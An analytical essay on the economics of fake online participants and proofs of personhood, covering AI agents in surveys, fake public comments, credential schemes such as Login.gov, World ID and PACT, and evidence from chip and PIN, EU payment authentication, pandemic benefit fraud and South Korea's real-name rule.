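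Each survey completed by software cost about five cents, while a human participant typically earns about $1.50. Anyone who can enrol fake participants therefore makes a profit of about $1.45 per survey. At five cents each, 52 fake answers would cost $2.60, and Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven major national polls before the 2024 American election.

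The experiment measured what an agent can do, but not how many survey answers are fake today. The evidence is better on people who use AI to help them answer. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of the participants they surveyed on Prolific, a popular research platform, had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. All of them could have passed a test of presence or uniqueness. Researchers who want people's own words need evidence of authorship, which is much harder to get.

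Researchers can put a price on the harm by estimating what it would cost to replace the affected interviews. Suppose 1,000 online interviews cost $10 each. Interviewing people at home costs $500 each, and using an online panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses costs $50 each. Recruiting by mail limits fakes because an operator can't invent new members, although a real member could still let a software agent answer.

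If the postal panel is good enough to replace the survey, the harm is the extra $40,000 it would cost, even though interviews at home would cost an extra $490,000. The harm is smaller still for some users. A shoe company that valued the answers at $15,000 would not pay $50,000 for them, so it would go without and lose the $5,000 by which the survey was worth more than it cost.

By these figures, the researcher who needs the answers should pay up to $40 per participant for a check that makes the cheap survey reliable, and the shoe company up to $5. Either amount would buy a fairly serious check at enrolment, especially since a panel can spread the cost over many surveys. Cheats can also spread the cost of forging a check. A fake member who completes 100 surveys a year earns $145, so a check that costs $20 to forge would deter nobody who expects to last a year. Panels would need to limit how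 many surveys each member can take or repeat the check.

No plausible price for a fake identity would stop someone who wants to move a national poll. If each one cost $20, 52 of them would cost $1,040. A polling firm has to stop that attacker by controlling whom it invites.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

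Fake comments came from both sides. A 19-year-old college student used software and invented names to send over 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules. On the other side, broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments, or 49 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all of these firms instead attached comments to the names of real people who had never agreed to them.

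A CAPTCHA on every comment would have been a weak defence. At the 10 cents to $5 per thousand that solving services now charge, the student would have paid between $770 and $38,500. The lower amount would probably not have stopped even a student, and the higher one would have been negligible for the broadband companies. Checking names against a register would have caught the people the student invented, but not the real names the marketing firms used, unless each person also had to approve the comment.

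In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, sent a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme 1,001 comments written by models far weaker than today's. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and Weiss then withdrew them. When people later tried to tell such comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, which suggests that readers can no longer identify fakes by their wording.

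The harm from fake public comments depends on what officials want from the comments. American agencies have to consider arguments, and 10,000 copies or a false name don't make a good argument worse. The harm is then mostly the extra work of sorting, which software can reduce. If officials or journalists treat the comments as a vote, the fakes ruin the count. But a poll would measure public opinion better anyway, because commenters are rarely typical, and even at $500 an interview, polling 1,000 people costs $500,000.

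Verifying everyone would have cost far more than the poll. Roughly 4 million comments in 2017 were genuine. If a proof of personhood had taken each commenter five minutes, they would have spent 333,000 hours on it, worth $8.3 million at $25 an hour. The FCC could not have justified that just to get an accurate count. A stronger reason for the check is to protect people from having comments filed in their names, but the FCC could have done much of that by emailing each named person to ask whether the comment was theirs.

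### When a good letter stops meaning much

AI can also destroy useful information even when everyone is honest about who they are. Employers used to learn something from a careful cover letter because writing one took effort, and effort came more easily to able and interested applicants. Economists call this a signal. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. Before language models became common, employers there were willing to pay noticeably more for workers whose applications fitted the job closely, but afterwards they weren't.

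Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to estimate what happens when written applications carry no information about ability. In the model, employers hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than before and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, a shift that no fraud total includes.

Even where letters still work as a signal, they can become more expensive, as *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows. To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose being taken for a strong candidate is worth £1,000 to any applicant, and each unit of polish costs a strong applicant £5 of effort and a weak one £10. The strong applicant spends £500 to add 100 units, because a weak one would have to spend the full £1,000 to match that and would gain nothing.

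Now both applicants can use AI, and a unit costs the strong one £3 and the weak one £4, including the fee. A weak applicant could copy 100 units for £400, so the strong one must add 250 units, which cost £750. Although each unit is cheaper, the strong applicant spends 50% more, and the employer learns the same as before. If standing out costs too much, strong and weak applicants may send the same letters, and then the employer learns nothing from them.

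Human verification doesn't restore this signal, since weak and strong applicants are both human. Employers need evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. If a long enough trial costs a weak applicant £1,000 of effort and a strong one £200, the strong applicant can prove their ability for £200 instead of £750. Vaccari also finds that requiring employers to offer more assessments of this kind can leave them knowing less about applicants. A company that sells AI assistance may change its product and prices to serve weaker applicants, who then copy the stronger ones. This result comes from a model with a single seller of AI, and it disappears when sellers of the same technology compete.

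An identity check would catch some fraudulent job applicants. The FBI describes people who use faked voices in online interviews, usually to get inside a company's network, and puts the reported losses from job fraud involving AI at under $13 million. Access to a network can be worth far more than the salary, so a firm hiring remote staff to work with sensitive systems has good reason to verify their identities.

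For most vacancies, the losses are modest. Suppose an employer can no longer rely on letters to choose interviewees, so it gives 20 applicants a supervised trial, at £45 each in pay and staff time. That costs £900 per vacancy. If AI agents also send 300 applications, and someone spends a minute on each at £20 an hour, that costs another £100. Checking that applicants are human could save only the £100.

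## What do identity checks and proofs of personhood cost?

An employer, bank or polling firm that wants better evidence than a CAPTCHA can give usually has to buy an identity check. The United States government publishes a price for one. Its General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, a single account that people can use on many government websites. Login.gov serves 52 government bodies, according to the trade news site Biometric Update.

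### What one government charges

GSA charges agencies separately for signing people in and for verifying who they are. Signing in shows only that the same account holder has come back. It costs an agency 10 cents for each person who signs in during a month, and less at high volumes. Verification compares a person's documents and face with official records. It costs $3 per person in the year they complete it and $1 in other years, and they must repeat it every five years.

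On that price list, an agency pays $13 over five years for someone who uses its site every month, with $7 going to verification and $6 to sign-ins. The cost of each use depends mostly on how often the person comes back.

| How often the person uses the account | Uses in five years | Total charge | Charge per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once only | 1 | $3.10 | $3.10 |
| Once a year | 5 | $7.50 | $1.50 |
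| Once a month | 60 | $13 | 22 cents |
| Once a week | 260 | $13 | 5 cents |
| Twice a day | 3,650 | $13 | 0.36 cents |

The average CAPTCHA takes 1.2 cents' worth of a person's time. The identity check costs less than a third of that per use if someone uses it twice a day, but four times as much if they use it once a week. The two break even at about four uses a week. People don't visit the tax office that often, but many log in, post or buy something several times a day on different sites, which is the main economic argument for a proof that works everywhere.

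The charge doesn't include people's time. If verification takes ten minutes, that time is worth $1.25 at $7.50 an hour, which is negligible over 3,650 uses. The time spent on each use matters more. Someone who takes three seconds to approve a request on their phone loses about 0.6 cents' worth of time, which brings the total to about 1 cent per use, hardly less than a CAPTCHA costs. The saving is large only if the browser presents the proof without the user having to do anything.

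The cost also depends on how long a proof lasts. If better forgeries forced everyone to repeat verification each year, the five-year cost would rise from $13 to $21, and the cost per use, at two uses a day, would rise from 0.36 to 0.58 cents.

Small agencies pay far more per person because GSA set a minimum charge of $2,500 a month, according to Nextgov's *GSA to pilot face matching technology this summer for Login* (2024). An agency with 1,000 people signing in each month would owe $100 in sign-in fees without the minimum, but with it would pay $2.50 per person. It would need 25,000 people signing in, or about 830 new verifications, each month to reach the minimum.

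### What the price leaves out

GSA's prices may not have covered its costs. Congress gives Login.gov no annual budget, so the service depends on its fees, but it also received $187 million from a federal fund for modernising technology. According to Nextgov, GSA was spending part of that money on verifying identities in 2024. GSA has since announced lower prices in *Login.gov Strengthens Service for the Public and Agency Partners*.

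GSA also buys verification from private firms. Biometric Update reported that it chose eight of them for contracts worth up to $194.5 million. The contracts run until March 2034 and don't oblige GSA to buy anything. If GSA passed on the full $3 for each new verification, $194.5 million would cover about 65 million people, or roughly a quarter of American adults.

Meanwhile other agencies spent about $209 million on commercial identity checks from fiscal year 2020 through 2023, or about $52 million a year, according to GAO. One likely reason is that until October 2024, Login.gov didn't meet the federal technical standard for verifying identity, which requires a biometric comparison or an appearance in person. The tax authority, the IRS, had security concerns about Login.gov and chose a private competitor, ID.me. When agencies don't trust a shared service, fewer of them share its fixed costs.

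The United States has roughly 265 million adults. At Login.gov's prices of $7 to $13 each, verifying all of them would cost between $1.9 billion and $3.4 billion over five years, or about $370 million to $690 million a year. The true cost would probably be higher, because the people who are hardest to verify would cost more than average.

Every European Union member state must provide at least one digital identity wallet, an app that holds an official identity record, by this month. The wallets are free for users, and taxpayers will pay for them. European governments already keep registers of their residents and issue identity documents, so the extra cost of proving that a holder is a person should be small. Porcelli uses this argument to support building proofs of personhood on the wallet, because enrolling people is the expensive part of any such scheme.

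### How a personhood credential works

Most websites don't need a visitor's name, so an identity document reveals more than necessary. A personhood credential would reveal less. Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that the holder's activity stay untraceable even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

Such secrecy sounds impossible at first, since someone has to check who Ana is before vouching for her. Porcelli shows how a site could get the proof without the name, using the European wallet and existing web standards:

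1. Enrolment. Ana's browser contacts an issuer, which asks her wallet to prove that it holds a valid state identity record. The issuer asks for no name or date of birth. It keeps only a pseudonym, which the wallet invents for that issuer, and a count of how often she has come back.
2. Issue. The browser makes up a batch of random numbers, disguises each one and sends them off. The issuer signs the disguised numbers, and the browser removes the disguise. It now holds signed tokens that the issuer has never seen.
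3. Presentation. When Ana opens a site, it asks for a token from an issuer that it trusts, and her browser sends one. The site checks the signature and makes sure that it has not accepted that token before. It does not contact the wallet or the issuer.
4. Limit. Each pseudonym gets a fixed number of tokens, k, per period. At the end of the period the issuer changes its signing key, and any unspent tokens expire.

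The disguise in the second step is called a blind signature, and David Chaum proposed it in the 1980s. In simplified form, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power d, then to the power e, and taking the remainder after division by n gives back the original number.

Suppose the token is x. The browser picks a random number r and sends the issuer x·r^e. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives x^d·r, and the browser divides by r to get x^d, the signature on x. Any site can check the signature by raising it to the power e and seeing whether the result is x. The issuer saw only x·r^e, which could have hidden any token because r was random, so it can't connect x with Ana when x later turns up at a website.

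Each check is a short calculation the site does itself, so each additional use costs almost nothing. The limit on use is also easy to calculate. If a site accepts three issuers and each gives 20 tokens per period, someone with one pseudonym at each issuer can open at most 60 sessions per period. If the site allows 100 pages per session, that person can view at most 6,000 pages.

At present the limit applies to each pseudonym, not each person. Porcelli acknowledges that the European wallet lets its owner delete a pseudonym and get another, so Ana could return to the issuer under a new one and collect 20 more tokens. Until the wallet's designers fix this, the scheme shows that some person vouches for a visitor but doesn't prevent a Sybil attack. A site also can't use the tokens to recognise someone it has banned. The credential that Adler and colleagues describe would make this possible, because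 each person would have a lasting pseudonym specific to each service, which the service could ban.

### Four things a proof can rest on

Any per-person limit on use must rely on something people can't easily get more of. Porcelli's scheme relies on a state identity record. World, Cloudflare's PACT and the *Human Challenge Oracle* rely on other things, so they differ in who pays and how much.

World scans a person's iris with the Orb, a device the size of a football, which turns the iris pattern into a 12,800-digit code. An app on the person's phone then stores the code (Fortune, 2026). When the person uses a service, the app proves that the code exists and sends a number that stays the same each time they return to that service. The service can therefore spot a second account without learning who owns it.

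World offers people cryptocurrency tokens for having their eyes scanned. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, counts 18,038,855 people enrolled and 932,131,422 tokens distributed. World's foundation sold tokens privately at an average of $0.2719 each, according to Biometric Update's *World raises $65M in token liquidation to fund more biometric Orbs*. At that price, World has given out about $14 in tokens per person enrolled. If each person uses it twice a day for five years, this comes to 0.4 cents a use, about the same as Login.gov.

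That $14 is a rough figure, because some of the tokens may have gone to people other than new users, and their price has changed since many users received them. From society's point of view, it is also a transfer to the people enrolled, and it leaves out the real cost of the Orbs and the staff who run them. But it gives some idea of what World had to offer people who saw no other reason to enrol.

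World aimed to reach a billion people and has reached under 2% of that. Offering the other 982 million the same amount would take $13.8 billion in tokens. The company was cutting staff by June, according to Gil (2026) in *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman's Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup*. It now plans to charge the applications that check users, keep the service free for individuals, and shrink its operations in most countries, Biometric Update reports. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong had banned it by mid-2025, according to Fortune (2025).

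The new customers are businesses that could lose a lot to impersonation. In October 2026 World announced that the video-call service Zoom, the investment firm Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck were adopting its technology (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). Zoom will show a blue badge beside people who have passed the check, and the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. A few dollars per employee is trivial for a company that might otherwise send millions to a deepfake of its finance director. But an iris code doesn't contain a name, so the employer must also link the code to a member of staff if the badge is to show that a caller is the finance director.

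PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, would avoid enrolment by relying on things people already have. Cloudflare announced it on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's *PACT* describes a design in which any site where a person has a paid subscription, an account in good standing or a verified phone number could act as an "anchor" and give that person's browser endorsements. At a new site, the browser swaps one endorsement for a credential issued by whoever manages access there, usually the site itself. The credential contains a hidden counter, which the site can raise when the visitor behaves well and lower when they don't, without seeing its value or recognising the visitor elsewhere.

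This would cost very little to run, since the anchors have already done the expensive part for their own reasons. Mozilla's example is a company that sells VPNs, which hide a user's location and which many sites now block. The company could vouch that each customer is a paying subscriber, and sites could then limit each customer separately instead of blocking them all.

PACT is not meant to prove that a visitor is a person. One person could hold several subscriptions, and a company that runs an AI agent could vouch for it. Mozilla argues that bots do harm mainly by acting on a scale no human could, so a site that can limit each visitor doesn't need to know anything else about them. That is reasonable for a shop whose servers are being overloaded by a bot, but limiting each visitor does not help an opinion poll, where 52 extra answers can be enough to distort the result.

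The privacy protection also lowers the cost of an attack. PACT hides which anchor vouched for a visitor so that a site can't learn where they have accounts. Every newcomer must therefore start with the same access, set at the level of the weakest anchor. If a site accepts both a $5-a-month subscription and a verified phone number, an attacker will use a phone number, which costs about 10 cents in the UK. Visitors with no endorsement could still get in by solving a CAPTCHA, which solving services do for half a cent or less. A site could give those visitors a lower limit and use the counter to cut off those who misbehave, but an attacker would still initially pay only the price of the cheapest way in.

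PACT is still a proposal. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that it was not live on 31 July and that the engineers have published early drafts of the protocols. Mozilla wants rigorous analysis of its privacy and security before anyone deploys it. Apple has run a narrower scheme since 2022, in which its devices attest that they are genuine. This spares users from CAPTCHAs, but Mozilla objects that using it across the web would tie access to expensive hardware from a few makers.

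The *Human Challenge Oracle* needs no special hardware and no lasting store of sensitive personal data, but it repeatedly requires a few seconds of live human effort for each account. If each test takes five seconds and someone takes one at every use, two uses a day for five years come to 3,650 tests and about five hours. At $7.50 an hour, that is $38, or three times Login.gov's charge. A weekly test would cost $2.70 over the five years.

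The weekly test is cheap for attackers too, at about a cent per test, or 54 cents a year for each fake identity. Because the test requires live effort, the thousandth identity costs as much as the first. A person can get a first identity document for a few dollars but cannot get a second at any official price. The money spent on enrolment pays for that limit.

| Design | What it rests on | Cost of enrolling one person | Cost of each later use | Status in December 2026 |
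|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Human Web | State identity record in a wallet | Little, where the state already issues the record | Close to nothing | Proposal; needs the wallets due this month |
| World ID | Iris scan | About $14 in tokens, plus Orbs and staff | Seconds, if a face check is required | 18 million people enrolled |
| PACT | Existing account, subscription or phone number | Close to nothing | Close to nothing | Proposal; early drafts |
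| *Human Challenge Oracle* | Live human effort | Nothing beyond opening an account | About 1 cent of time per test | Initial study |

### Renting a human

Since nobody can get a second credential from an honest issuer, an attacker has to borrow one. This happened on Idena, where people proved they were human by taking tests at the same time all over the world. Porcelli cites research by Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues, who found that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. "Puppeteers" ran most of these hidden pools of accounts, and at best they paid the real people for the use of their keys. A human passed every test, as intended, but the accounts no longer belonged to independent people.

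AI agents can now hire people. Porcelli also cites Mehta's study of a marketplace where agents offer to pay human workers, and a third of the offers come through automated channels. The tasks include credential fraud and getting past login checks, and the median price is $25.

Even when people rent out their credentials, the rent sets a price on forgery. Operators on Idena paid $20 a month, so a fake account there has to earn more than that every month, whereas one built on a British phone number has to earn back 10 cents once. One student filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality under invented names. If each comment had required a different person's credential, he would have needed 7.7 million willing people and, even at $1 each, $7.7 million. A CAPTCHA for each comment would have cost him at most $38,500 in total. But rents like Idena's would not stop someone who needed only a few dozen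 fake accounts to swing a poll.

The price of renting someone's proof of personhood depends partly on how poor that person is. World gave about $14 in tokens to each of the 18 million people it enrolled, and some of them might rent out their proof for a similar amount.

Being able to reuse a credential across sites also makes renting one cheaper. If Ana's credential works on 50 sites, she can spread the cost of enrolment over all her visits, but a renter can use it on the same 50 sites. At $20 a month, each fake identity costs 40 cents per site a month. Limiting each person to one account per site doesn't prevent this, because lenders lose nothing on sites they never use. Credentials that work on fewer sites would be harder to exploit but more expensive for honest people.

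The rentals are hard to detect because people also have good reasons to let software act for them. If Ana gives her AI agent some of her tokens so that it can answer buyers, the website cannot distinguish this from a sale to a stranger. Porcelli accepts this and relies on the limit that whoever holds the tokens can appear only as many times as one pseudonym allows.

A service can make it more expensive to rent someone else's ID by checking that the owner is present. Before a Zoom call, someone with a World ID has to look into their phone's camera, and the app compares their face with the record made at the Orb. Someone who lends out their ID would have to be present for each check, so they could no longer earn money from it passively. The check also takes honest callers a few seconds, so it suits a confidential meeting better than a comment form.

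Cryptographers have proposed other deterrents. One would reveal a token's owner if the token is used more than a set number of times in one place. Another would let the buyer steal one of the seller's secrets, to discourage people from helping strangers. Porcelli notes that neither is part of the current standards, and adding them would mean changing the wallet. The first could also expose an honest person whose agent visited a site too often by mistake.

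Bans may work better if the credential gives each service a lasting pseudonym for its holder. Suppose a man values a site at $5 a month, and there is a one-in-two chance that the site will catch his rented-out account and bar him for a year. Lending the credential costs him $30 on average, so he would refuse $20 for it. He loses nothing if he is banned from a site he has never visited, so bans work best on services that almost everyone uses.

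An attacker might also go to an issuer instead of individual people. An issuer that signs tokens without checking anyone can supply machines with as many as they need, and every site that trusts it will let them in. Sites can stop accepting the issuer's tokens, but someone has to notice the problem first. Accepting many issuers helps people who lack one kind of document, but it also gives attackers more issuers to bribe.

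## Did losses fall where stronger checks became compulsory?

Few laws have required people to prove that they are human, so the best evidence comes from rules requiring similar proof. Britain made shoppers prove that a bank card was theirs, and the European Union made payers prove that they controlled an account. American states checked the identities of unemployment claimants, and South Korea required name checks for commenters on large websites.

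A drop in losses after a new check doesn't prove that the check worked, because other things change at the same time. Fraud can also move to places without the check, which criminologists call displacement.

### Chip and PIN

Before chip and PIN, British shoppers swiped a card's magnetic stripe and signed a slip. Thieves could copy the stripe onto another card and forge the signature. The new cards carried a chip that is much harder to copy, and shoppers typed a four-digit number instead of signing. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the scheme began on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory on 14 February 2006 in shops that had the equipment. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* reports that banks and payment firms spent over £1 billion on cards, terminals and teaching customers.

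The banks' trade association, APACS, and its successors published losses for each kind of fraud. The Register (2005) gives most of the 2004 figures.

| Kind of fraud on British cards | 2004 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cards stolen in the post | £73 million | £40 million in 2005 |
| Lost and stolen cards | £114 million | £54 million in 2008 |
| Counterfeit cards | £130 million | £170 million in 2008, £48 million in 2014 |
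| Account takeover and false applications | £37 million | £47 million in 2008 |
| Purchases made remotely | £151 million | £215 million in a recent half-year |

Chip and PIN made stolen cards less useful in shops, and losses on them halved. Counterfeit fraud at first rose by nearly a third, because thieves copied British cards and used the copies in countries where machines still read the stripe. *UK card fraud on the rise* reports that fraud abroad jumped 126% in a year, while American Banker reports that losses inside the UK had fallen sharply since 2004. This contrast is the best evidence that chip and PIN caused the fall in UK losses, because the same cards were safer where terminals read the chip than where they read the stripe.

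The new terminals also helped thieves, according to Anderson and colleagues, because customers were now typing PINs in many more places and criminals could plant more devices to steal the PIN along with the card's data. Counterfeit losses fell much further once other countries adopted chips, which the United States began doing in 2015. UK Finance puts the fall in British losses to counterfeit cards at 95% over 20 years.

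Remote purchases don't use the chip or the PIN, and losses on them have nearly tripled. Total losses fell from £505 million in 2004 to £440 million in 2005 but reached £677 million in 2008 and £845 million in 2018, according to slides from the University of Cambridge (2020). These totals include remote banking fraud, so not all of the rise is card fraud.

Much of the growth in remote fraud would probably have happened anyway. It was already growing by 24% a year in 2004, before most shoppers used a PIN. From 2001 to 2008 it rose 243%, but online shopping rose 524%, according to Electronic Payments International. Fraud per pound spent therefore fell by about 45%, although this comparison is rough because remote fraud also includes phone and mail orders. But *UK card fraud on the rise* reports that remote fraud grew 44% in a single year after PINs became compulsory, so thieves may well have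 switched to remote purchases faster than shoppers did.

Banks' reported losses can also fall because banks shift them onto shops and cardholders. Anderson and colleagues suspect this explains part of the drop after 2008.

Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of what the £1 billion bought. PYMNTS's *Chip And PIN's Impact On UK Card Spend And Fraud* gives a fall of £81.9 million a year in counterfeit losses by 2014. Adding the falls in the table for lost cards and cards stolen in the post brings the saving to about £175 million a year. If the equipment lasted ten years, it cost £100 million a year and saved £1.75 for each pound spent. Displacement reduces that figure:

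| Share of the saving that reappears as other fraud | Net saving per year | Saved per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | £175 million | £1.75 |
| A quarter | £131 million | £1.31 |
| 43% | £100 million | £1.00 |
| Three quarters | £44 million | 44p |

The estimate is too high for the early years, when counterfeit losses were still rising. It may be too low for later years, because card spending grew and fraud would probably have grown with it. The £1 billion also paid for more than security, since the same technology later made contactless payments possible. Anderson and colleagues counted only about a third of the cost of such systems as a defence against fraud. If only that third is counted, Britain saved about £5.25 for each pound spent, and the scheme paid for itself unless more than 80% of the savings were lost to fraud elsewhere.

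### Strong customer authentication

The European Union then required stronger checks on remote payments. Strong customer authentication asks a payer for two independent proofs, such as a password and a code from the payer's own phone. For a remote payment, the code works only for that amount and that recipient, so a thief can't reuse it for a different payment. The rule has applied since September 2019, but it was harder to put into practice than expected, according to the European Commission's *Review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023). Britain completed its rollout in March 2022.

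The law lets payment firms skip the check in some cases, such as small payments, regular bills and purchases that software rates as low-risk. In exchange, the firms bear the loss if a payment turns out to be unauthorised. These exemptions let regulators compare payments with and without the check. Card payments without authentication within the European Economic Area had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

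Payments that skip the check have a higher fraud rate than those that undergo it, even though payment firms are supposed to skip it mainly when fraud is unlikely. The comparison also includes contactless payments in shops, where fraud is very rare. Together, these facts suggest that the check reduces fraud by more than half on the riskiest payments.

Before-and-after evidence is much weaker, because complete figures start only in 2022. For remote card fraud in 2019, The Paypers' *PSD2 in the UK* gives €1.5 billion, while Forter (2026), a company that sells fraud prevention, gives €1.87 billion, which may be the total for all card fraud. The EBA and ECB's figures imply about €1.1 billion in 2024. The older figures probably included Britain, which the 2024 figure excludes, so the apparent fall may partly reflect the change in coverage.

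The fraud rate on card payments was also about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA than when the payment was domestic. Weaker authentication may explain some of this gap, because recipients outside the EEA may not have to authenticate payers. But authenticated payments to those countries also had much higher fraud rates than payments within the EEA, so something else must explain much of it.

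The exemptions show where fraud goes. These are the losses on remote card payments that skipped the check in the second half of 2024:

| Reason for skipping the check | Fraud per €1,000 spent |
|---|---|
| Recipient on the customer's trusted list | €0.20 |
| Secure corporate payment system | €0.20 |
| Software rated the payment low-risk | €0.80 |
| Small payment | €1.10 |
| Seller charges the card under an earlier agreement | €1.20 |
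| Recurring payment | €1.30 |
| Other, including payments that firms classed as outside the rule | €1.60 |

The average for all remote card payments in 2024 was €0.91. Software that picks low-risk payments does about as well as that average, with almost no effort from the customer. Payments under earlier agreements do worse. An AI agent that shops for its owner would probably use a similar agreement, where the owner approves the agent once and is absent for later payments.

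If the check halves fraud within the EEA, it prevented roughly €0.4 billion of card fraud in 2024. This estimate assumes that the check caused the whole difference between the two groups of payments, and that it covered 64% of card spending within the EEA, the same share as overall.

Results were less encouraging for bank transfers, where criminals stole about €2.5 billion in 2024, 24% more than in 2023. The share stolen by tricking customers into paying rose from 65% to 74%, or from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while losses from other transfer fraud fell slightly. The check can't stop a payment by a customer who has the right phone and password but believes the criminal's story.

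This kind of fraud grew by more in one year than authentication seems to save on cards annually. Some of that growth would have happened without the rule, since criminals were getting better at finding and persuading victims. But if a quarter of it came from criminals switching from card fraud, that would cancel about a third of the saving.

If a check takes 20 seconds and a shopper's time is worth €15 an hour, each check takes about 8 cents' worth of time. If authentication cuts the fraud rate on online purchases from 0.18% to 0.09%, it prevents 9 cents of fraud on a €100 purchase, which is about the value of the time lost. It prevents 45 cents on a €500 purchase and less than 1 cent on a €10 purchase. An exemption for small payments therefore makes sense even though their fraud rate is above average.

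Some shoppers also abandon their purchases when asked to authenticate. Forter estimates that sellers can lose up to 8% to 10% of their revenue, according to The Paypers. Forter's own 2026 report gives a lower range, with sellers who handle authentication well completing 1% to 7% more purchases. One clothing seller increased the share of its payments that skipped the check from 2.5% to 93%, and completed purchases rose 1.7%. If that seller earns €20 on each €100 sale, the extra sales are worth 34 cents per €100 of its original sales, nearly four times the fraud that authentication would have prevented in the example above.

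Forter profits from helping sellers skip these checks and presumably publishes its best results. A sale that one shop loses is also not a loss to society if the customer buys the same thing elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues similarly note that most people who avoid online shopping for fear of fraud still buy in ordinary shops. Still, the evidence shows why a shop may want less checking than a regulator does.

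### Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

In 2020 the United States quickly added emergency unemployment programmes. Applicants to the programme for self-employed workers could at first largely vouch for themselves. That December, Congress required states to verify these applicants' identities, and many states hired companies such as ID.me to do it.

Federal estimates of the fraud differ enormously:

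- The Labor Department identified about $2.2 billion of payment errors that were probably fraud, but GAO notes that this figure left out the emergency programmes.
- GAO's first estimate for all the programmes was more than $60 billion. It reached that number by applying the low end of the department's fraud rate for ordinary benefits to all spending.
- GAO then sampled payments and used a statistical model to fill the gaps. In GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), the result is $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all benefits.

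The Labor Department replied that GAO's method probably overestimates fraud, as Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports. The department did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic.

GAO's figure is a single total that covers months before and after states added the checks, so it isn't evidence of whether the checks reduced fraud. A fall in losses after December 2020 would also be hard to interpret, because the emergency programmes ended in September 2021 and fewer people were claiming by then. Comparing states that added checks early with those that added them late would be a much better test. Researchers would still have to account for fraud moving elsewhere, because a criminal with stolen identities can apply in another state.

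States had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments by May 2023, about 1% of what GAO estimates criminals took. Congress later cut hundreds of millions of dollars of aid to states, which GAO said would hurt fraud prevention, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). When so little is recovered, blocking a fraudulent payment saves almost its full value.

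The cost of the check itself is therefore a minor consideration. If 13 of 100 applicants are fake and each fake would collect $10,000, checking all 100 at Login.gov's price of $3 costs $300. The check pays for itself if it stops at least one fake in 400.

Delays to honest people matter much more. Suppose the check delays payment to each of the 87 real applicants by three weeks, and each week without money costs a family $200 in late fees, borrowing and missed meals. The delays then cost $52,200 in total, so the check has to stop about 40% of the fakes to be worthwhile. If only one honest applicant in ten has to wait, the check has to stop about 4%.

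These numbers are invented. Many payments would have been late even without identity checks, because demand for benefits was, according to GAO, unprecedented. A fair estimate of the harm would count only the weeks of delay that the checks added.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried to reduce online abuse rather than theft. After several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, a 2007 law made large websites verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post. Users gave their national registration number, but sites could display a nickname. Online libel carried up to three years in prison. The law covered 37 websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, then 153 after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 in 2009.

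Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected posts from a political forum on a large portal where people used nicknames. The share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after it. Over the same months of 2006, without the law, the share rose from 5.95% to 6.68%. If 2007 would otherwise have followed the same pattern, the law cut the share by about 2.2 percentage points. The effect seemed to last, as the share fell from 5.58% to 3.26% over six months, while the counts for 2006 imply a rise from about 5.6% to 7.2%.

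For comparison, the share of posts with swear words barely changed, from 4.66% to 4.71%, on a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. This fits the idea that the law worked by making people feel traceable, since the newspaper's commenters were already traceable.

On the portal forum, the law prevented about 420 posts containing swear words each month. If all of the forum's roughly 2,900 monthly participants had spent five minutes verifying themselves, that would have taken about 240 hours, or about three minutes for each such post prevented over a year. The true figure is lower because most large sites had already verified their users. By this measure, the law looks well worth the time spent on verification.

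Other evidence is much less favourable. A study by the country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012), which cites TechCrunch. People who wanted to post abuse could use foreign sites that the law didn't cover, according to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*. If half of the abuse that disappeared from the forum moved to such sites, the time spent per abusive post prevented doubles to six minutes. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy* also finds that comments on the portal Daum fell at first, so some of those who stopped posting may have had nothing abusive to say.

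Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites in the two weeks before the April 2012 election. The government had already announced it would repeal the law, and only some sites still verified their users. On those sites, 18.1% of comments contained insults, compared with 11.5% on the others. The difference remained when Cho and Kwon compared people who wrote similar amounts.

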